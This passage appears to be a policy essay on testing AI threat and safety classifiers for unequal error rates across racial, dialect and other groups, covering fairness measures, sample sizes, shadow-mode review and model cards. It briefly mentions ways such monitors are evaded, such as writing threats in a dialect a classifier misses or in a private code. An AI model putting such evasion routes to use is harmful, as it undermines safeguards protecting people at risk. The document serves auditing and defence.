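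Economists and statisticians found the same problem in studies that compare how often police searches turn up drugs on drivers of different races. False-positive rates have this problem too. If one group's harmless chats include more borderline ones, perhaps because more of its members write crime fiction, a single standard will produce a higher false-positive rate for that group. Still, a gap in false-positive rates measures a difference in how often harmless people are flagged, while a gap in precision may reflect only a difference in how many dangerous people each group contains.

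### Equal errors, one threshold or least harm

People who want equal error rates argue that harmless users don't deserve a higher risk of being flagged because of how other members of their group behave. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to equalize error rates in a finished classifier by adjusting the thresholds separately for each group.

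In the 10-million example, the company could raise the threshold for the smaller group until its false-positive rate fell from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. That would spare about 1,000 harmless conversations from review. If recall fell from 90 to 80 percent as a result, the classifier would miss one more of the group's ten real threats. Many people would accept that trade, but the method has other problems. The company would have to guess each user's race or dialect, and the FTC already criticizes the common method of inferring race from surnames and addresses, citing critics who report high error rates for minorities. Someone planning an attack could also try writing in whichever dialect had the higher threshold.

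American courts may also object to a threshold that depends on a user's race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, New Haven refused to promote firefighters based on an exam on which white candidates had done better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. The case concerned employment, but the same objection could apply to threat classifiers.

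A company could also equalize the rates by wrongly flagging 0.2 percent of everybody's harmless chats, but in the example this would raise the number of false flags from 11,000 to 20,000 and help no one. So equal rates are a poor goal unless the company also commits to not raising anyone's rate.

Those who favor one threshold for all think the same evidence should lead to the same response, whoever wrote the chat. Corbett-Davies and Goel defend this view in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), arguing that a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treat people with the same risk alike. Forcing error rates to match across groups can mean ignoring risks in one group that the decision-maker would act on in another, which may leave members of the first group less safe.

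A single threshold for everyone is fair in principle, but it assumes that a given score means the same thing in every group. One image filter scored the same harmless description far higher in African American English than in standard English. If a threat classifier did the same, a single threshold would flag speakers of African American English on weaker evidence. In criminal justice, researchers can check for this by comparing how often people in each group are rearrested at each score. A chat company seldom learns which users were dangerous, so it can't run the same check. One threshold is fair only after the company has fixed the scores, and better training data is a more promising remedy than separate thresholds.

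The third view is that errors matter only through the harm they do. A simple rule from decision theory is to act when

chance of a real threat > C ÷ (B + C)

where B is the harm that acting on a real threat prevents and C is the harm that acting does to a harmless person. Suppose stopping an attack is worth 1,000 units, having a stranger read a chat costs its writer 1 unit, and a needless police visit costs 100. The company should then read any chat with at least a 0.1 percent chance of being a real threat, but should not call the police below about 9 percent. The units are arbitrary, but the gap between the two thresholds follows from any weights that treat a police visit as much worse than a stranger reading a chat.

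This approach also accounts for the higher risk that police visits carry for some people. If a visit does 200 units of harm to a man with psychosis, the threshold for sending officers to his home rises from 9 to about 17 percent. But it would be wrong to give mentally ill users more room to make threats just because police treat them badly, and a company that applied the rule by race would face the *Ricci* problem again. A better response is to reduce the harm, for instance by asking for a crisis team instead of armed officers. That would protect harmless people in every group, and those at greatest risk would benefit most.

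The weakness of harm weighting is that someone has to choose the weights. A company that may owe damages for missed attacks, but not for needless police visits, has a financial reason to set C too low. Harm weighting is therefore more trustworthy if outsiders can see the weights. It also can't replace a count of errors, because the harm to a group depends partly on how many errors it suffers.

The most workable combination for threat flagging is probably to compare false-positive rates at the flagging stage, where they are easiest to estimate, and to weigh harm when a reviewer considers a ban or referral. Equal precision is the least useful target because it depends on base rates that nobody knows.

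### When a low false-positive rate is bad news

A classifier that never flagged members of a group would have a false-positive rate of zero for that group, but it would miss every threat they made. Real systems can also flag a group too rarely, as OpenAI's moderation service seemed to do with African American English in the 2026 dialect audit.

Suppose a threat classifier flags 0.05 percent of one group's harmless chats and 0.1 percent of everyone else's. It catches three of the group's ten real threats and 90 percent of the threats from everyone else. The group has a lower false-positive rate, but its members may also be less protected. People often threaten partners, relatives and neighbors, so many of the seven missed threats may be aimed at others in the same group.

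Evaluations therefore need to report recall alongside the false-positive rate, and to break errors down both by the group of the person writing and by the group of the person in danger, because the results may look quite different. GLM, for example, did not flag a murder threat against a woman but flagged the same threat when the target was trans, though the same man could have written both. A threat classifier that regularly made this mistake would wrongly flag fewer men who were only venting about women. Its false-positive rate for male users would look excellent, but that figure would leave out the women threatened by men who really meant to hurt them.

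## How could unequal errors be measured before deployment?

A company can test a threat classifier for unequal errors before any user loses an account because of an error. It would need harmless conversations from every group it wants to compare, and far more of them than published audits use. No AI company appears to have published such a test, but researchers and companies have tried most of its parts on other systems.

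### Fixing the question first

Before it sees any results, the company should write down which groups it will compare, which threshold it will use, and at which stage it will count errors. It should count them both when the classifier flags a conversation and after human review, since reviewers can widen or narrow a gap between groups.

The choice of threshold can greatly change the measured false positive rate. Sabadin and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard, a small guard model that labels text safe, controversial or unsafe. When they counted only "unsafe" as a flag, it flagged 40 to 50 percent of harmless sentences that resembled hate speech in ten of eleven languages. When they also counted "controversial," it flagged 78 to 85 percent. Error rates measured at one threshold therefore don't apply if a company launches the classifier at a lower one.

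The company also has to decide what "harmless" means, for example whether it covers a man who rants about killing his brother-in-law and then does nothing. *GLiGuard* reports that a notable portion of one guard model's false positives came from debatable labels, and concludes that the model's true false-positive rate is lower than its scores suggest. That may be right, but developers who recheck only the texts their model got wrong can find only the label mistakes that lowered its score. A fair recheck would also include a sample of the texts it got right.

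### How many conversations?

The usual formula for comparing two groups' false-positive rates, p₁ and p₂, is:

conversations per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size and a 5 percent chance of reporting a gap when none exists.

| False-positive rates to tell apart | Harmless conversations per group | False flags to expect in each group |
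|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
| 0.3% and 0.1% | 7,800 | 23 and 8 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 | 47 and 24 |
| 0.15% and 0.1% | 78,400 | 118 and 78 |
| 0.02% and 0.01% | 235,000 | 47 and 24 |

Detecting that one group's false-flag rate is twice another's takes about 70 false flags in total, however rare they are. If false flags are ten times rarer, the test needs ten times as many conversations.

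A small test suite can't show that a classifier's false positive rate is very low. Suppose a classifier flags none of 500 harmless texts. By the rule of three, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its false positive rate is about 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6 percent. At that rate, it could produce up to 60,000 false flags in 10 million harmless chats. The company would need to test about 3,000 harmless texts without an error to show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, and 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01 percent. HateCheck has too few harmless sentences for either, and they are deliberately difficult, so the error rate on them is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary chats.

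Small test suites are good for finding faults because errors on difficult texts are common. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the usual error rate is 10 percent, testing about 200 cases per language gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a language whose error rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 cases per language. Testing a threat classifier on a few hundred difficult texts could therefore reveal that it misreads a dialect, and checking live chats could then show how often that happens.

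The figures in the table assume that every conversation is independent, but one person's chats tend to resemble each other. A novelist who writes about the same murder every night, for example, adds many chats to the sample but little new information. With 20 chats per person and a correlation of 0.05 between the results of any two, the test needs 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, times as many conversations. To tell 0.2 from 0.1 percent, it would need about 46,000 conversations from 2,300 people in each group.

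### Where the harmless chats come from

The company could pay a panel of users to let it score their conversations and to answer questions about their race, first language, religion and health. This would provide the most realistic chats, but people who write about abuse or violent fantasies may be the least willing to join, and those who do join may write more carefully once they know about the test. A panel would therefore probably understate the false-positive rate for the people most at risk of a false flag.

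Members of the affected groups could fill this gap by writing difficult test cases. Native speakers could write angry jokes in their dialect, survivors' advocates could write requests for help that quote a threat, and people with OCD could describe their intrusive thoughts. Sabadin and colleagues recommend that native speakers write or check every case, and that each harmful text have a harmless counterpart with nearly the same wording. Their example is "don't tell your mum about our chats," which could come from a stranger writing to a 13-year-old or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. They know of no public dataset with such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams. They also want developers to keep the cases out of training data and replace them regularly, because harmful language changes quickly.

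Matched pairs need the least data because each text serves as the comparison for the other. The company can also compare the two scores in a pair directly. If a harmless chat scores 0.1 in standard English and 0.6 in a dialect, the classifier has a problem even when neither score reaches the threshold for human review.

Wang and Song, who swapped seven groups' names into each sentence, measured a group's excess error with this formula:

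excess error = average over sentences of (error for this group − average error for the other groups)

Among hateful sentences, changing only the group's name changed the model's verdict 10.5 percent of the time with Hy4 and 0.9 percent of the time with MiniMax. Hy4 had the higher overall accuracy, 0.959 against 0.953, so a company that chose between them on accuracy would have picked the less consistent model.

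### Dialect that people would really write

Matched pairs that differ only in dialect are hard to make. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, examined a well-known set of tweets in African American English that crowdworkers had rewritten in standard English. The instructions told workers to spell out acronyms, correct punctuation and delete emoticons, so the standard versions are also more formal. Workers were supposed to keep most swear words but often removed them. In over 10 percent of pairs, a search for common swear words found more in the original than in the rewritten version. On these pairs, a classifier that reacted only to swearing would seem to penalize the dialect.

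Harvey and colleagues also advise against using language models to write dialect, because earlier studies found that the models exaggerate its features. The 2026 audit of image filters used dialect text written this way. Harvey and colleagues prefer Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules from a linguists' database of 235 features across 51 dialects of English. Speakers of several dialects have checked the program's output.

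Many of Multi-VALUE's Chicano English prompts came out identical to the standard ones, which would hide any gap, and some Appalachian prompts changed so much that the researchers had to replace them. The program also changes mainly grammar rather than vocabulary. The 2022 study that replaced swear words in African American English tweets suggested that word choice caused more of the false flags than grammar, so a test with Multi-VALUE alone could miss most of the problem. Harvey and colleagues consider text from real speakers the best option. A company with OpenAI's budget has little excuse not to pay for it, but a volunteer auditor may have only Multi-VALUE.

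### Shadow mode and blind reviewers

Next, the company runs the new classifier in shadow mode on live chats while the old one remains in use. Reviewers read the chats the new classifier flags, but its flags trigger no action against users. If a reviewer finds someone planning an attack that night, the company should still send that chat through the ordinary process and record that it did.

Reviewers should get the flagged chats mixed with a random sample of unflagged ones, with the classifier's score and the user's group hidden. Comparing a rate of 0.2 percent in one group with 0.1 percent in another takes 47,000 chats, but reviewers would read only about 71 flagged chats plus the random sample.

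The closest published example is *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), which studied 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash. A language model screened each conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. Clinicians read the conversations that the model flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had missed, and confirmed 80 cases. In 77 of them, Ash had given the user crisis resources anyway.

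Clinicians also labeled 600 random conversations without seeing which ones the language model had flagged. Six involved suicide risk or self-harm, and the model had flagged all six. It had also flagged five of the 594 harmless conversations, for a false-positive rate of 0.8 percent and a precision of 55 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.3 to 1.9 percent. A sample this size could show that the model flagged fewer than 5 percent of harmless conversations, but it would be far too small to detect that one group's false-positive rate was twice another's.

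Random samples reveal less about missed threats. About one in 100 of Ash's sampled conversations involved suicide risk or self-harm, but real threats on a general chatbot are probably thousands of times rarer. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, the classifier missed ten threats. A team that read 10,000 random unflagged conversations would have about a 1 percent chance of finding even one.

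Reading chats that scored just below the threshold is more productive than reading a random sample. In September 2025, clinicians also reviewed the 318 conversations that the language model had flagged in only one or two of its four runs, and found none in which Ash had failed to give crisis resources to someone who needed them. To compare recall between groups, a company would also need realistic threats that people write for the test. About 200 per group would be enough to distinguish a recall of 90 percent from one of 80 percent. The random sample is still useful because reviewers who know that every chat was flagged may start to see danger in all of them.

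Two clinicians agreed on 332 of the 343 conversations they both judged, and a third settled the rest. Reviewers may agree less often about threats, just as the readers in Chicago agreed less often about aggression. In the French part of Sabadin's test, native speakers labeled 55 percent of the supposedly harmless look-alikes as hateful. The company should therefore calculate each gap twice, once counting disputed chats as harmless and once counting them as threats. If a gap disappears in one version, it may come from how threats are defined rather than from the classifier.

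### Who belongs to which group?

A company rarely knows its users' race, religion or history of abuse, and most users would not want it to. A panel of people who report these details themselves gives the best answers, but even the smaller sample of 23,500 conversations requires about 1,200 people from each group at 20 chats per person.

The cheaper option is to guess each user's group from a proxy, such as a surname, address or writing style. Proxies are often least accurate for the smallest groups. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) reports the accuracy of a common method that infers race from surname and address. Accuracy here is the chance that the method rates a random member of a group as likelier to belong to it than a random outsider, so random guessing would score 0.5. The method scored above 0.9 for most groups but only 0.77 and 0.61 for the two smallest.

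A proxy for dialect that makes random mistakes hides part of the gap in false positive rates. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.2 percent of harmless chats by dialect speakers and 0.1 percent of everyone else's. Suppose also that dialect speakers wrote 70 percent of the harmless chats the proxy assigns to them and 5 percent of those it assigns to everyone else. The measured rates would then be 0.17 percent and 0.105 percent, a gap of 0.065 percentage points instead of 0.1.

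| | Proxy says dialect speaker | Proxy says everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 70% × 0.2% + 30% × 0.1% | 5% × 0.2% + 95% × 0.1% |
| Measured false-positive rate | 0.17% | 0.105% |

The measured ratio is about 1.6 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, and the company would need about 51,000 conversations per group instead of 23,500 to detect it. If a small panel reveals how often the proxy is wrong, the company can recover the true difference:

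true gap = measured gap ÷ (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.065 ÷ 0.65 = 0.1 percentage points

The correction works only if the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, which is doubtful for dialect. A proxy that relies on slang will find the speakers who use it most, and the classifier may flag those same people most. The measured gap would then reflect heavy slang users and exaggerate the risk for the whole group. A proxy can cheaply track a known gap from month to month, but the company needs the panel to establish the gap's size.

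Some groups have no acceptable proxy. Software that guessed which users had been raped or had OCD would create the kind of record that makes people afraid to confide in a chatbot. For these groups, the company should rely on volunteers and written test cases, and label chats by what they contain, such as a quoted threat, instead of by who wrote them.

### Gaps that appear by chance

Companies will want to compare more than two groups, and the gap between the best and worst results will then look large even if the classifier treats every group alike. Sabadin and colleagues simulated languages that all had a true error rate of 10 percent and recorded the average gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst measured results.

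| Languages compared | 100 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Threat classifiers would have the same problem. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless chats in each of ten groups, and the company tests it on 23,500 harmless chats from each. The average group would have about 24 false flags, but by chance the highest would typically have about 31 and the lowest about 16. A report that one group had nearly twice as many false flags as another would be accurate, even though the classifier's underlying error rate was the same for both.

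The bootstrap, the usual way to put an interval around such a gap, fails here. It redraws the sample many times and recalculates the gap each time. In the simulations, its intervals never included zero when the true gap was zero, because the worst result minus the best can't be negative. When the true gap was 10 points, its 95 percent intervals contained that value only 64 to 76 percent of the time.

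Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test. The tester randomly shuffles the results among the languages, keeping the number of cases in each the same, and records the gap between the best and worst languages. After thousands of shuffles, the tester can compare the real gap with the gaps that chance produces. If several test sentences come from one template, their results have to move together.

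They compared the gaps in error rates between languages with those expected by chance for five systems: a word list, a toxicity classifier and two kinds of guard model, one in two sizes. For the word list, the gap in false flags was 52.7 points, against 8.5 expected by chance. For the larger Qwen3Guard model, the gap was 11.2 points against 11.6 expected, so there is no evidence that it over-flagged some languages more than others. But its gap in missed hate speech was 68.6 points against 23.5 expected, which an audit limited to false positives would not have detected.

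An audit that counts only false positives can make the language that models handle worst look like the one they handle best. All three guard models flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi written in Roman letters than in any other language, but they also missed more veiled hate speech in it than in any other.

Sabadin and colleagues work for or advise Tuteliq, which sells detection systems, so they have a stake in how people think about these failures. Their simulation results don't depend on that stake, and Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, had already found the same inflation in many common measures of group gaps. After they corrected for it, differences between groups in one real dataset were no longer statistically significant. The results for the guard models are less secure because the tests used hate speech, while the models were built to judge requests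 to a chatbot.

### A rule for launching

Before it sees the test results, a company should decide how large a gap in error rates between groups is acceptable for launch and show that rule to somebody outside the company. If it decides afterward, it will be tempted to accept the gap it has.

If a company may launch a classifier whenever a test finds no significant gap between groups, the easiest way to pass is to run a small test. Suppose two groups each have 24 false flags from 23,500 harmless chats. The observed rates are identical, but the 95 percent interval for their ratio runs from about 0.6 to 1.8, so one group's true rate could still be nearly twice the other's. A better rule would require the upper end of that interval to be below a limit, such as 1.5. If the true rates are equal, a company needs about 96 false flags in each group to have an 80 percent chance of passing. At a false-positive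 rate of 0.1 percent, that takes about 96,000 harmless chats per group, four times as many as it takes to detect a doubled rate.

The limit of 1.5 and the choice of fairness measure are both judgments. The rule also needs a minimum recall for each group and a maximum false-positive rate for everyone, so that the company can't pass by ignoring a dialect or flagging everyone more. It should also state what happens after a failure. For example, the company might retrain the classifier and test it again on fresh chats, since the classifier could pass on the old ones just by being fitted to them.

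### A model card with a gap in it

In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document describing how a model works and how well it performs, with results by race for a classifier that looks for images of child sexual abuse. According to Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, the main detection signal caught about 61.3 percent of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups, so it missed images tagged as Black two and a half to four times as often as the others.

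This gap in misses suggests that the software protects Black children less well, but we can't tell from it whose harmless family photos the software flags. The racial tags are also imperfect. Rodriguez and colleagues note that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, and appearance is presumably what an image classifier reacts to.

OpenAI's model card is still the best precedent for a threat classifier, because the company measured errors by race and published a result that made its product look bad. Rodriguez and colleagues say that other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers are better or worse.

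NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation, let OpenAI train and test the classifier on images from past cases, under restricted access. There seems to be no comparable archive of chats by people who later attacked someone, let alone one that records each writer's race. A model card for a threat classifier could report false-positive rates from a panel, but its recall figures would have to come mostly from invented threats.

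OpenAI compared its new CSAM classifier with its existing tool on images uploaded by users and estimated that the new one would flag 48 percent fewer images while finding about as much abuse, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If both tools find the same number of abusive images, the new one's precision is about 1.9 times as high. A company could run the same comparison on chats in shadow mode, then repeat it for each group. OpenAI could publish its results in its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027.

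### Testing from outside

Harvey and colleagues designed their method for people without inside access. The auditor chooses a chatbot, collects realistic questions, rewrites them in several dialects, sends them through the ordinary app and compares the answers.

Researchers tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with 720 prompts in six varieties of English and four levels of formality, the lowest of which included typos. Rufus gave more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to prompts in standard English. Much of the trouble came from questions that left out "is," as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do. Rufus got 25 of 36 such questions about products wrong, usually searching for other products instead of answering. It got 6 of 108 wrong when the question included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?"

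A few dozen prompts can reveal a large fault, but not one that affects two chats in a thousand. Harvey and colleagues sent their prompts by hand, which would be impractical for 47,000 conversations. An outsider could count how often ChatGPT ended harmless violent stories in two dialects, but would risk losing their account. Testing Amazon's Rufus carried little such risk because the prompts came from shopping questions that Amazon had published.

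Harvey and colleagues also built a copy of Rufus from a public language model and what were apparently Rufus's own instructions. The copy and the original agreed more than 90 percent of the time on whether to express uncertainty. But the researchers warn that a copy can't be used to judge anything that depends on separate safeguards around the model, and a threat classifier is such a safeguard. Outside auditors would therefore need OpenAI to score the texts they supply, which it could do without revealing its threshold or anyone's chats.

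### Outcomes known only for some people

After deployment, the company mostly learns what happened to the people it referred to police. Suppose the classifier flags chats from 1,000 people in each of two groups, and reviewers refer ten people from the first group and 30 from the second. Police find a real danger in three cases from each. The company still doesn't know whether any of the 990 and 970 people it didn't refer were dangerous. If it trains the next version on all referred chats as examples of threats, the second group will supply three times as many examples, although police found the same number of dangerous people in both.

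Blind labels avoid part of this problem because they cover chats that nobody escalated. Assigning flags to reviewers at random would also help, because strict and lenient reviewers would then get similar cases. If the strict ones refer twice as many people and police find no more real dangers, most of the extra referrals were probably mistakes. Both methods can show whether the company treats similar chats differently, though not what a user would have done.

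Pre-launch results will also go out of date. Some people will stop confiding in ChatGPT after reading about an arrest, slang will change, and a new version of the chatbot may put more violence in its stories. Users also invent language that test designers could not anticipate. One Ash user explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colors for how close the person was to doing it. When the user later wrote only in that code, the safety classifier did not trigger. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the classifier, the threshold or the chatbot, and keep the panel running between tests.

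### Privacy, attackers and delay

The test itself intrudes on privacy, because strangers read the chats of people who did nothing to attract attention. The clinicians in the Ash study read 600 such conversations. But in the previous section's example, reviewers read about 1,000 extra chats for every million written by a group with a doubled false-positive rate. If a few hundred readings help the company remove that gap, strangers read fewer private chats overall.

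The group labels are the greater danger, since a leaked list of gay, Muslim or mentally ill users could ruin lives. An outside body could hold the panel's answers, receive the flags from the company and return only totals for each group. In a very small group, people can be identified even from totals, so the outside body would have to withhold some of them.

Another objection is that published results would help attackers. If a model card shows that a classifier misses most threats in one dialect, someone planning violence could use that dialect. This is a good reason to be careful with recall figures, but a much weaker reason to hide false-positive rates, from which an attacker learns little about what the classifier misses. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that organizations need to know where a classifier fails so they can send those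 cases to human reviewers or add other safeguards. OpenAI also limited who can use its image classifier. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organizations must apply and show that they can review what the classifier flags and report it to NCMEC. A company could similarly publish the gaps in its threat classifier's false-positive rates and show the recall figures to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

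Delay is the most serious objection, because a classifier in shadow mode stops nobody. But if an older classifier is already running, users keep that protection during the test, and the delay lets through only the extra threats the new one would have caught. A service with a billion weekly users is unlikely to lack traffic for the test. Recruiting the panel and writing the difficult cases will take longer, but the company can do both while engineers are still building the classifier.

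If there is no older system, or an attack has just exposed a hole in it, the company could launch immediately, before the full test, provided that flags lead only to human review, two people must agree before any ban or referral, and the company publicly commits to a date for the test. Requiring equal results before every launch could backfire. If OpenAI's old image tool had the same racial gap as its new one, such a rule would have kept the old tool in use, and reviewers would have kept looking at nearly twice as many flagged images to find the same amount of abuse.
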